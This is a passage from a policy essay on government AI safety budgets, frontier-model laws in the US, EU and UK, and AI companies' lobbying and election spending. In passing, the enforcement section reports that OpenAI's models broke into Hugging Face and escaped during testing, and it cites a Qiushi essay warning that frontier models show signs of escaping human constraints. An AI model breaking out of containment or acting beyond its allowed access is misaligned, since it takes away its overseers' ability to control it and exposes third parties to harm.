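### British budgets

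Britain's AI Security Institute is much better funded than CAISI. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models, often before their release, and does its own research on how to control them.

The government's 2025 spending plan allows the fairest comparison because the amounts being compared come from the same budget. The plan set aside £2 billion for AI, including £240 million for the institute and up to £500 million for a unit that backs British AI companies, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The institute's share was therefore 12 percent.

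The gap looks similar in research funding. Britain's public research funder has committed £1.6 billion to AI from 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That averages £400 million a year, six times the institute's budget. In June 2026, a minister gave the House of Lords a different £1.6 billion figure, which combines a £500 million fund for AI companies with a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Anyone adding up British spending could easily confuse the two figures or count some of the money twice.

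In October 2026 the government announced a further AI package. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, put the total at more than £600 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £415 million of it under security:

- £165 million for protection against biological threats
- £130 million for cyber defence
- £120 million extra for the AI Security Institute

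The institute's extra money was twice the £60 million that the government added to its fund for British AI companies. This is good evidence that governments do not always prioritize capability when they allocate new money.

How much of the package counts as safety spending also depends on the definition of safety. The biological money includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect outbreaks and other threats, many of which would exist without AI. Much of the cyber money will buy AI tools. A count limited to work on the dangers of AI models themselves might include only the institute's £120 million, or at most a fifth of the package.

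Governments also announce money that comes from companies. The biosecurity laboratory will get up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which probably cost the companies less than their face value. When the UK government launched its AI plan in January 2025, it publicised £14 billion of investment by three companies. A year later, its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) put the investment pledged since the launch at £68 billion. That is about 1,000 times the £66 million for the institute, but the pledges may take years to fulfil, while the £66 million is one year of public spending.

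Companies also pay for some public safety research. The institute's Alignment Project funds outside research on making AI act as intended, and £5.6 million of the project's £27 million comes from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This adds to the safety budget, but the institute then relies partly on money from a company it may have to criticise.

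### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Transformer reported in *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that, more than a year after the office's launch, the safety unit still had no head and the office had no lead scientific adviser. The office has since appointed an Oxford professor as adviser.

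The European Commission has said it invests about €1 billion a year in AI through its research and digital programmes. In February 2025 it announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion, but companies had pledged €150 billion of that.

China does not publish figures that allow a similar comparison. A state-backed fund for AI companies, registered in January 2025, has capital of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion), which it can invest over many years. China's counterpart to the safety institutes is a network of existing research bodies and has no published budget.

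The table compares these figures. Each row covers one period as far as possible, and it marks private money that a government announced.

| Government and period | Safety testing or regulation | Infrastructure, research and adoption | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, fiscal 2026 | CAISI: $11 million | Energy Department AI: $889 million | Gates and Szakal; Department of Energy |
| US, fiscal 2027 request | CAISI: $28 million | Energy Department AI: $1.97 billion | The same |
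| UK, 2025 spending plan | Institute: £240 million | Rest of the AI plan: £1.76 billion | Civil Service World |
| UK, per year | Institute: £66 million | Public AI research: £400 million | AI Security Institute; UK government |
| UK, October 2026 | Institute: £120 million extra | Fund for AI companies: £60 million extra | HM Treasury |
| UK, January 2025 | – | **Private:** £14 billion | UK government |
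| EU, 2026 | AI Office: over 140 staff, over 40 on safety | About €1 billion a year | Pisonero Hernández; European Commission |
| EU, February 2025 | – | **Private:** €150 billion; public: €50 billion | European Commission |
| China | No published figure | State-backed fund: 60 billion yuan in total | Company registration |

### Testing is cheap

Governments have a good defence of these ratios because testing AI costs much less than building the infrastructure for it. Testing models for dangerous abilities takes skilled people, access to the models and a fairly modest amount of compute, whereas a supercomputer needs thousands of chips, a building and a power supply.

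Suppose a government employs 150 testers at £200,000 each and gives them £20 million for compute and outside research, for a total cost of £50 million a year. If the team can already test every important model, doubling its budget may achieve little. If the government then buys a £750 million supercomputer for its universities, safety's share of its AI spending falls sharply, even though the testing is as good as before.

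Safety and infrastructure spending also overlap. The AI Security Institute has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which is counted as infrastructure. If the institute used 4 percent of the programme, £60 million counted as infrastructure would be safety spending, nearly as much as the institute's yearly budget.

This defence works better for Britain than for the United States or the EU. If testing is cheap, a government that values it has little excuse for underfunding it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain, a policy organisation, found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

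The defence also covers testing but not research. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Testers can find such a problem with little compute, but solving it may take a lot, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found.

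A larger budget would not give the institute access to models, either, because British law doesn't oblige developers to provide it. In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations to examine Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. By September, the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The AI Office can demand access, but its safety unit is less than half the size of the institute's technical staff.

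### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and the EU signed a declaration that warned of possible catastrophic harm. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, whose mission, according to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

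The tone changed two summits later, in Paris in February 2025. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes a meeting that concentrated on economic opportunity. The American vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. The name had also changed, from AI Safety Summit to AI Action Summit, and India called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit.

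In June 2025 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a statement on AI and prosperity. Kraus found that the word "safety" never appeared in it. A text can address a danger without using that word, but Kraus also read the statement for its content. The main concerns it raised were the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology, and it didn't mention fraud with fake video or AI-assisted biological weapons. In a 2023 code of conduct, the G7 had asked developers to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves.

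The two leading AI safety institutes, in Britain and the United States, dropped "safety" from their names in the same year. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said its scientists would not decide what counted as bias or discrimination, but would still study how AI "could undermine human control". The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a few months later. Its new duties included protecting American technology from what the government called burdensome foreign regulation.

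Kraus thinks the American change happened partly because some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. If so, the government may have dropped the word without dropping work on biological weapons or loss of control. The budgets partly support this reading. Britain set aside £240 million for its institute four months after renaming it, and the Trump administration later asked Congress to more than double CAISI's funding.

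### Safety language returns

By late 2026 leaders were again talking about control of AI. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he believes AI may be nearing the point where it can improve itself without human direction.

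Britain will lead the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants members to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact's four guardrails would cover human oversight, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI from people who would misuse it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

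Those two countries had begun to discuss the subject. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said AI should stay "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted that this appeared in no written statement from the talks. Because only the American side has described the agreement, and only orally, it would be very hard to show publicly that either government had broken it.

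The same month, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself smarter, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

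Party officials are among Qiushi's main readers, so the essay's warnings about AI are probably not just an attempt to slow down the Americans, whose best models are some months ahead of China's. That motive would better explain a speech to foreign diplomats. The essay still doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything.

The older language persisted in the United States. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeated that he would not slow the technology down. Later that month he presented the voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence.

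Budgets can also contradict speeches. The Energy Department's budget document mentions money from Congress to develop "state-of-the-art self-improving AI models" for scientific research. Burnham was worried about self-improving AI, though these systems may be much more limited than the ones he fears.

### Laws on frontier models in America

The slogan that regulation follows safety has held only in part in America. As warnings grew, some states imposed more legal duties, while the federal government moved in the opposite direction.

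California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and not punish employees who report certain dangers. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation.

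SB 53 would have mattered in the 2025 disputes over Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's missing report on GPT-4.1. The law requires a report by the day of release and uses the amount of training compute to determine which models count as frontier models, so a company can no longer decide that by choosing a label. However, companies still write their own frameworks, so the state can punish them for breaking their commitments but not for committing to too little.

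New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

These fines are tiny for the largest developers. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The laws therefore rely mostly on publicity and on companies' reluctance to be caught breaking the law.

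The federal government instead removed requirements on AI developers. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Later that year, Kraus notes, Congress considered banning most state AI laws without replacing them with a federal law. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. Such an order can discourage states from passing new AI laws, although it can't repeal existing ones.

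### Europe's duties and their delay

The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, such as one behind a chatbot, to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Companies whose models could cause large-scale harm must also assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks and biological incidents among the dangers they must address.

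These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now demand documents and access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

For Anthropic, a fine of 3 percent would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate, or 11 days of revenue. If a developer could break a rule to avoid a six-week delay costing between $0.6 billion and $1.6 billion, as estimated earlier, doing so would stop being profitable once the chance of the full fine rose above about 30 percent at the low end, or 80 percent at the high end. The fine is therefore a serious deterrent only if the Commission is likely to find a violation and punish it heavily.

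Other parts of the AI Act, which cover "high-risk" uses such as software that sorts job applications, were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission's original proposal tied the delay to technical standards that were not ready. A summary by the Council of the EU also mentions lighter registration and monitoring duties for some high-risk systems.

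The EU relaxed its rules for organisations that use AI but kept its rules for the companies that build the most capable models. According to Lawfare, the delay leaves the powers over general-purpose models untouched. The same amendment gives the AI Office oversight of more systems built on those models and, from 2 December 2026, bans AI made to produce non-consensual sexual images. People whose job applications go through unregulated software may reasonably feel that the EU put their safety second.

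### Enforcement so far

A few days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Europe's association of small digital firms complained that the EU's response had been "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. A Commission official said the AI Office intended to have a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

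The Commission has since become firmer. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the kind of testing in which the models escaped. If they are right, the law may not apply to some of the riskiest work until a developer puts the model on the market.

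No fine for a frontier developer under the EU's general-purpose AI rules or California's law appears to be public. That is weak evidence about either law, because both are new and investigations take time.

There are some signs that binding duties change what companies do. Five developers published or expanded safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. In 2025 xAI also signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for meeting the new duties, though Meta refused to sign any part of the code.

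All of this concerns documents, which companies can change without changing how they train or release a model. A better test would compare how promptly developers published safety reports before and after January 2026, with smaller companies, which SB 53 mostly exempts, as the comparison group. Evidence that the AI Office had made a company fix a dangerous model would be stronger still.

Britain has no comparable law. In March 2026 the government told Parliament that it would legislate on the basis of evidence "where any serious gaps exist", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. Developers can withhold models from the institute, which seems a fairly serious gap. A parliamentary committee asked for an AI bill in September, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles first. For now, the government is asking companies to be transparent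 and offering to evaluate their models.

The government is moving faster on cybersecurity. A bill now before Parliament would require essential services, data centres and others to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would toughen fines for carelessness. The bill does not yet cover the government's own services, although one of the attacks Burnham cited was on the work and pensions department. He has promised only to review whether it should cover them.

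China already requires companies to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment, though these rules have mostly covered what chatbots may say. In November its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng (2026).

### What governments want from AI

One reason governments favour capability is economic growth. Britain promised to "win the global race" when it launched its AI plan, and the three companies' £14 billion came with a promise of 13,250 jobs. A minister can point to those jobs before the next election, but nobody will notice if testing prevents a disaster.

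Military power is another reason: an army with better AI may find targets faster or need fewer soldiers, so defence ministries worry about what a rival might build. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, warned that nations that fail to master AI risk losing control over their own security, according to the UK government's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. The American research council describes the aim of federal AI research as "U.S. global dominance in AI".

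Rivalry with China strengthens both motives. Kraus reports that in 2024 an American commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for more powerful AI. States that fear losing to a rival are tempted to cut precautions, like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The country that builds the best AI keeps most of the economic and military gains, while a catastrophe would harm every country.

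France's behaviour suggests how much these interests matter. In 2022 it proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in arguing that companies should regulate themselves. Kraus points out that this reversal came a year before Trump's re-election, so American pressure can't explain it. Between the two positions, ChatGPT was released and a French start-up, Mistral, raised €105 million to compete with it. Several things changed at once, but France became less willing to regulate frontier developers at about the time Mistral became one.

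The same reasoning makes Britain's enthusiasm for safety a little less impressive. Its best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, so if strict rules reduced the laboratory's profits, much of the loss would fall abroad. Britain's safety institute also gives the country influence that its AI industry alone would not. Yet Britain spends real money on the institute, and strict rules could make it harder to build the bigger AI industry it wants. The United States and China have more to lose from a binding agreement, so signing one that limited their own developers would be much stronger evidence of commitment than Burnham's speech.

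## How companies lobby and spend on elections

Companies try to influence the laws that would bind them, and what they ask of lawmakers can differ from what they say in public.

### What lobbying totals show

Companies that lobby the US Congress must report their spending every quarter. The table gives rounded totals from those reports up to 2025, the last full year.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
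| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | $26.3 million |
| Anthropic | $0.3 million | $0.7 million | $3.1 million |
| OpenAI | $0.3 million | $1.8 million | $3.0 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI spent almost the same amount on federal lobbying in 2025, though they disagreed that year about whether Washington should override state AI laws. Lobbying reports list the bills and subjects a company lobbied on but not which side it took, so readers can't tell spending for a safety rule from spending against it. Letters and draft bills are better evidence of a company's position. Meta's total also covers privacy, child safety and competition law, and none of the totals include lobbying in state capitals or Brussels.

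### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply.

| Company | Earlier public position | Position on SB 1047 | Main request or objection |
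| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Altman asked the US Senate in 2023 to license powerful models | Opposed | Leave the matter to the federal government |
| Google and Meta | Both made the 2023 White House commitments | Opposed | Meta feared liability for what others did with its open models |
| Anthropic | Amodei called for regulation in the Senate in 2023 | Cautious support after amendments | No new state agency, and fewer lawsuits before any harm occurs |
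| xAI | Musk had long called for oversight | Musk said California should probably pass it | None |

OpenAI's position was consistent with Altman's earlier request for a federal agency. But no comparable federal bill was close to passing, so in practice leaving the matter to the federal government meant having no such law.

Wiener accepted several of Anthropic's changes, and the company then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

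Amodei gave his own account in a December 2026 post on X, which ifeng's Chinese-language *Training Claude while putting the brakes on AI?* (2026) translates in full. He says he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks because he thought Newsom would veto it unless at least one big AI company stayed neutral. By his account, Anthropic tried to soften the other companies' opposition and nearly succeeded, but they found even the amended bill too strict. One investor made a mafia-style threat to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright, while safety advocates attacked the company for weakening it.

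Nobody can check most of this, but the published letters are consistent with it. They are also consistent with a company wanting credit for supporting a weaker law. Either way, most of the other large companies opposed SB 1047, even though it exempted almost every start-up. Their opposition is hard to reconcile with the view that big developers want regulation to keep out small ones.

### The EU AI Act

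OpenAI had already asked for lighter duties in Europe. EU governments were considering whether to treat general-purpose AI as "high-risk", which would have required extensive testing and documentation. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although customers could use it in high-risk ways. TIME published the paper in June 2023.

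OpenAI also asked to be allowed to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without a lengthy new assessment, which could have made its models safer. Its main request would have shifted the burden from OpenAI to its customers.

The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk, and set separate duties for the models behind it. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments to OpenAI's, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's lobbying changed the text. OpenAI said policymakers had asked for its comments.

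The paper predates Altman's Senate testimony by eight months, so OpenAI could have changed its mind. But eight days after testifying, Altman said in London that the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He took this back within days.

### Who may regulate

Since 2025 the main dispute in America has been over preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested to the White House that companies working voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. That June, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a proposed ten-year freeze on such laws. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he called ten years far too long given the pace of AI.

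The two companies also differed over SB 53, California's 2025 law on safety frameworks. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Amodei says Anthropic had drafted a stronger version, but the bill's author compromised to keep at least one other large company neutral. He adds that Anthropic then pushed for stronger bills in five other states and played a key role in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois.

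Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from some lawsuits over catastrophes if they had published safety reports. Anthropic opposed the bill.

By the summer of 2026, members of Congress were combining safety rules with preemption of state laws in their proposals. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state laws.

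OpenAI published a plan for federal rules in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan covered preemption of state laws in far more detail than how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. A law written that way could remove state rules long before the federal ones were working.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

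Eight days after OpenAI's plan, Anthropic published a rival framework arguing that preemption "should be surgical", leaving states free to regulate whatever the federal law did not cover. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. A spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

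| Question | Public framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, last edited 29 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI speeding up AI research | A model could be blocked only over the first three |
| Power to stop a model | The government could block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk | A federal judge could halt a model for 45 days at the Commerce Department's request |
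| Danger required | Catastrophic | Imminent, with over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously hurt |
| State laws | Narrow preemption, and none without a strong federal law | Preemption that Amodei later called too broad |

The framework's terms come from Quartz (2026) and Anthropic (2026). The 45-day limit comes from *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026).

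The draft also barred every other federal body from suspending a model's development or use. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. He also thought the draft was much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's bill. Within days Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

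Amodei says congressional offices had asked for the framework in legislative language, and his staff wrote the draft quickly as one piece of a larger package. He admits he hadn't read it, which makes a deliberate plan by him less likely, but lawmakers were reading it. In the same post, he writes that Anthropic advocates exactly the same things everywhere as in its published proposals, but by his own description the draft differed from those proposals on state laws.

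He does defend making the government follow a set procedure, such as going to court, before it blocks a model. He thinks agencies that must persuade a judge are more rigorous than agencies with arbitrary power, which often become lax because nobody makes them justify their decisions. This is possible, but he gives no example of either. A court hearing would also protect Anthropic from a hostile administration, and the company had good reason to want that protection after its fight with the Pentagon.

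### Election money

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes its aim as discouraging politicians from regulating AI.

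By mid-October 2026, Leading the Future had spent only $28.4 million, including $8.2 million to oppose Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, in a race for Congress. Bores lost to a candidate who also endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group even spent $200,000 on a congressman who had co-sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act.

Leading the Future's donors were also losing interest. The group reported no new donations in the third quarter, and an adviser to Conway said he regretted giving. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected. The money was Brockman's own, but OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had helped found the group.

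| Group | Known backers | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, Conway, Brockman | $28.4 million spent; over $20 million left, including affiliates |
| Public First | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic; $3 million given to a group backing Wiener for Congress |
| Tomorrow Together | Not stated | $4 million in announced spending |
| Guardrails Alliance | Not stated | $1.65 million in new donations; $1.2 million spent against Leading the Future's candidates |

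All the groups except the first support AI safety rules, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave some of the money on that side. Meta has separate groups for state elections, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that their budget was $65 million.

Anthropic's $20 million is more than six times what the company spent on federal lobbying in 2025, and the money helped the legislator who wrote a bill that Anthropic had once found too strict. That is fairly good evidence that the company wants some regulation. The money could also earn Anthropic goodwill with the people who will decide what that regulation looks like.

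Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Hashim and Irwin's publication, Transformer, which had openly welcomed Leading the Future's troubles, judged afterwards that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It also said AI seemed to have decided few votes outside some local contests, so the money may not have made much difference for either side.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

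On 30 November, when he announced Anthropic's training delay, Amodei also outlined what a federal law should contain:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would also have to submit to tests and independent audits.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.
- The government could block a training run or a release.

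This time Dario Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states could add to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a large company can absorb and a start-up can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The classic account of regulatory capture is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep competitors out.

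A fixed compliance cost would take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.07 percent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, while a company with revenue of $600 million would pay over 8 percent. But Anthropic's June framework applied only to developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and had either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending. A typical start-up would pay nothing, and the burden would be heaviest, relative to size, for companies just above the thresholds. In October Sacks objected that the computing threshold would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Falling chip prices will bring more models over that threshold,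 but their developers would still be exempt until they also passed the revenue or spending threshold.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability. But liability does little to deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway. Sacks also comes from venture capital, which funds the start-ups he wants to protect, so his argument deserves the same scrutiny as Amodei's.

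Some supporters of AI regulation also worry about regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants rules but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei first called for a slowdown when Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares.

### Whom the rules would bind

A company's proposal is better evidence of sincerity if it would burden that company more than its rivals. Audits cost a leading company less relative to its size than they cost its rivals, so proposing them is weaker evidence. The waiting period is harder to judge because its effect on the leading company depends on how Congress writes it.

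Suppose Northmere, the invented company, is 90 days ahead of its closest rival, and the law makes companies wait 75 days before using a new model for research. If the wait applies to every new model, Northmere can start on day 75 and the rival on day 165, so Northmere keeps its whole lead. If the wait applies only to models stronger than any that already exist, the rival doesn't have to wait and can start on day 90, which cuts Northmere's lead to 15 days. Northmere might ask for the first version whether or not it was sincere, but it would never ask for the second if it wanted to burden its rivals.

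Amodei wants rules that bind every developer, so his waiting period is closer to the first version and is weak evidence about his motive. Other parts of his plan are harder to explain as regulatory capture. An industry seeking protection would normally want immunity from lawsuits and a single federal rule, but he rejects immunity and mostly opposes a single federal rule. Blocking powers would also threaten Anthropic at least as much as its rivals, because Anthropic often has the most capable model.

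Anthropic has already adopted weaker versions of some of these rules. It gives outside evaluators access, but its own wait is 14 days, shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require. The gap could mean that it fears falling behind rivals, or that it supports the longer wait only because rivals would have to wait too.

Better evidence will come when Congress amends a real bill. Before the vote, Anthropic could publish a letter supporting a version that blocks models but lacks the court procedure it prefers, or one that exempts a mid-sized competitor. OpenAI could do the same for a bill that leaves state laws in place.
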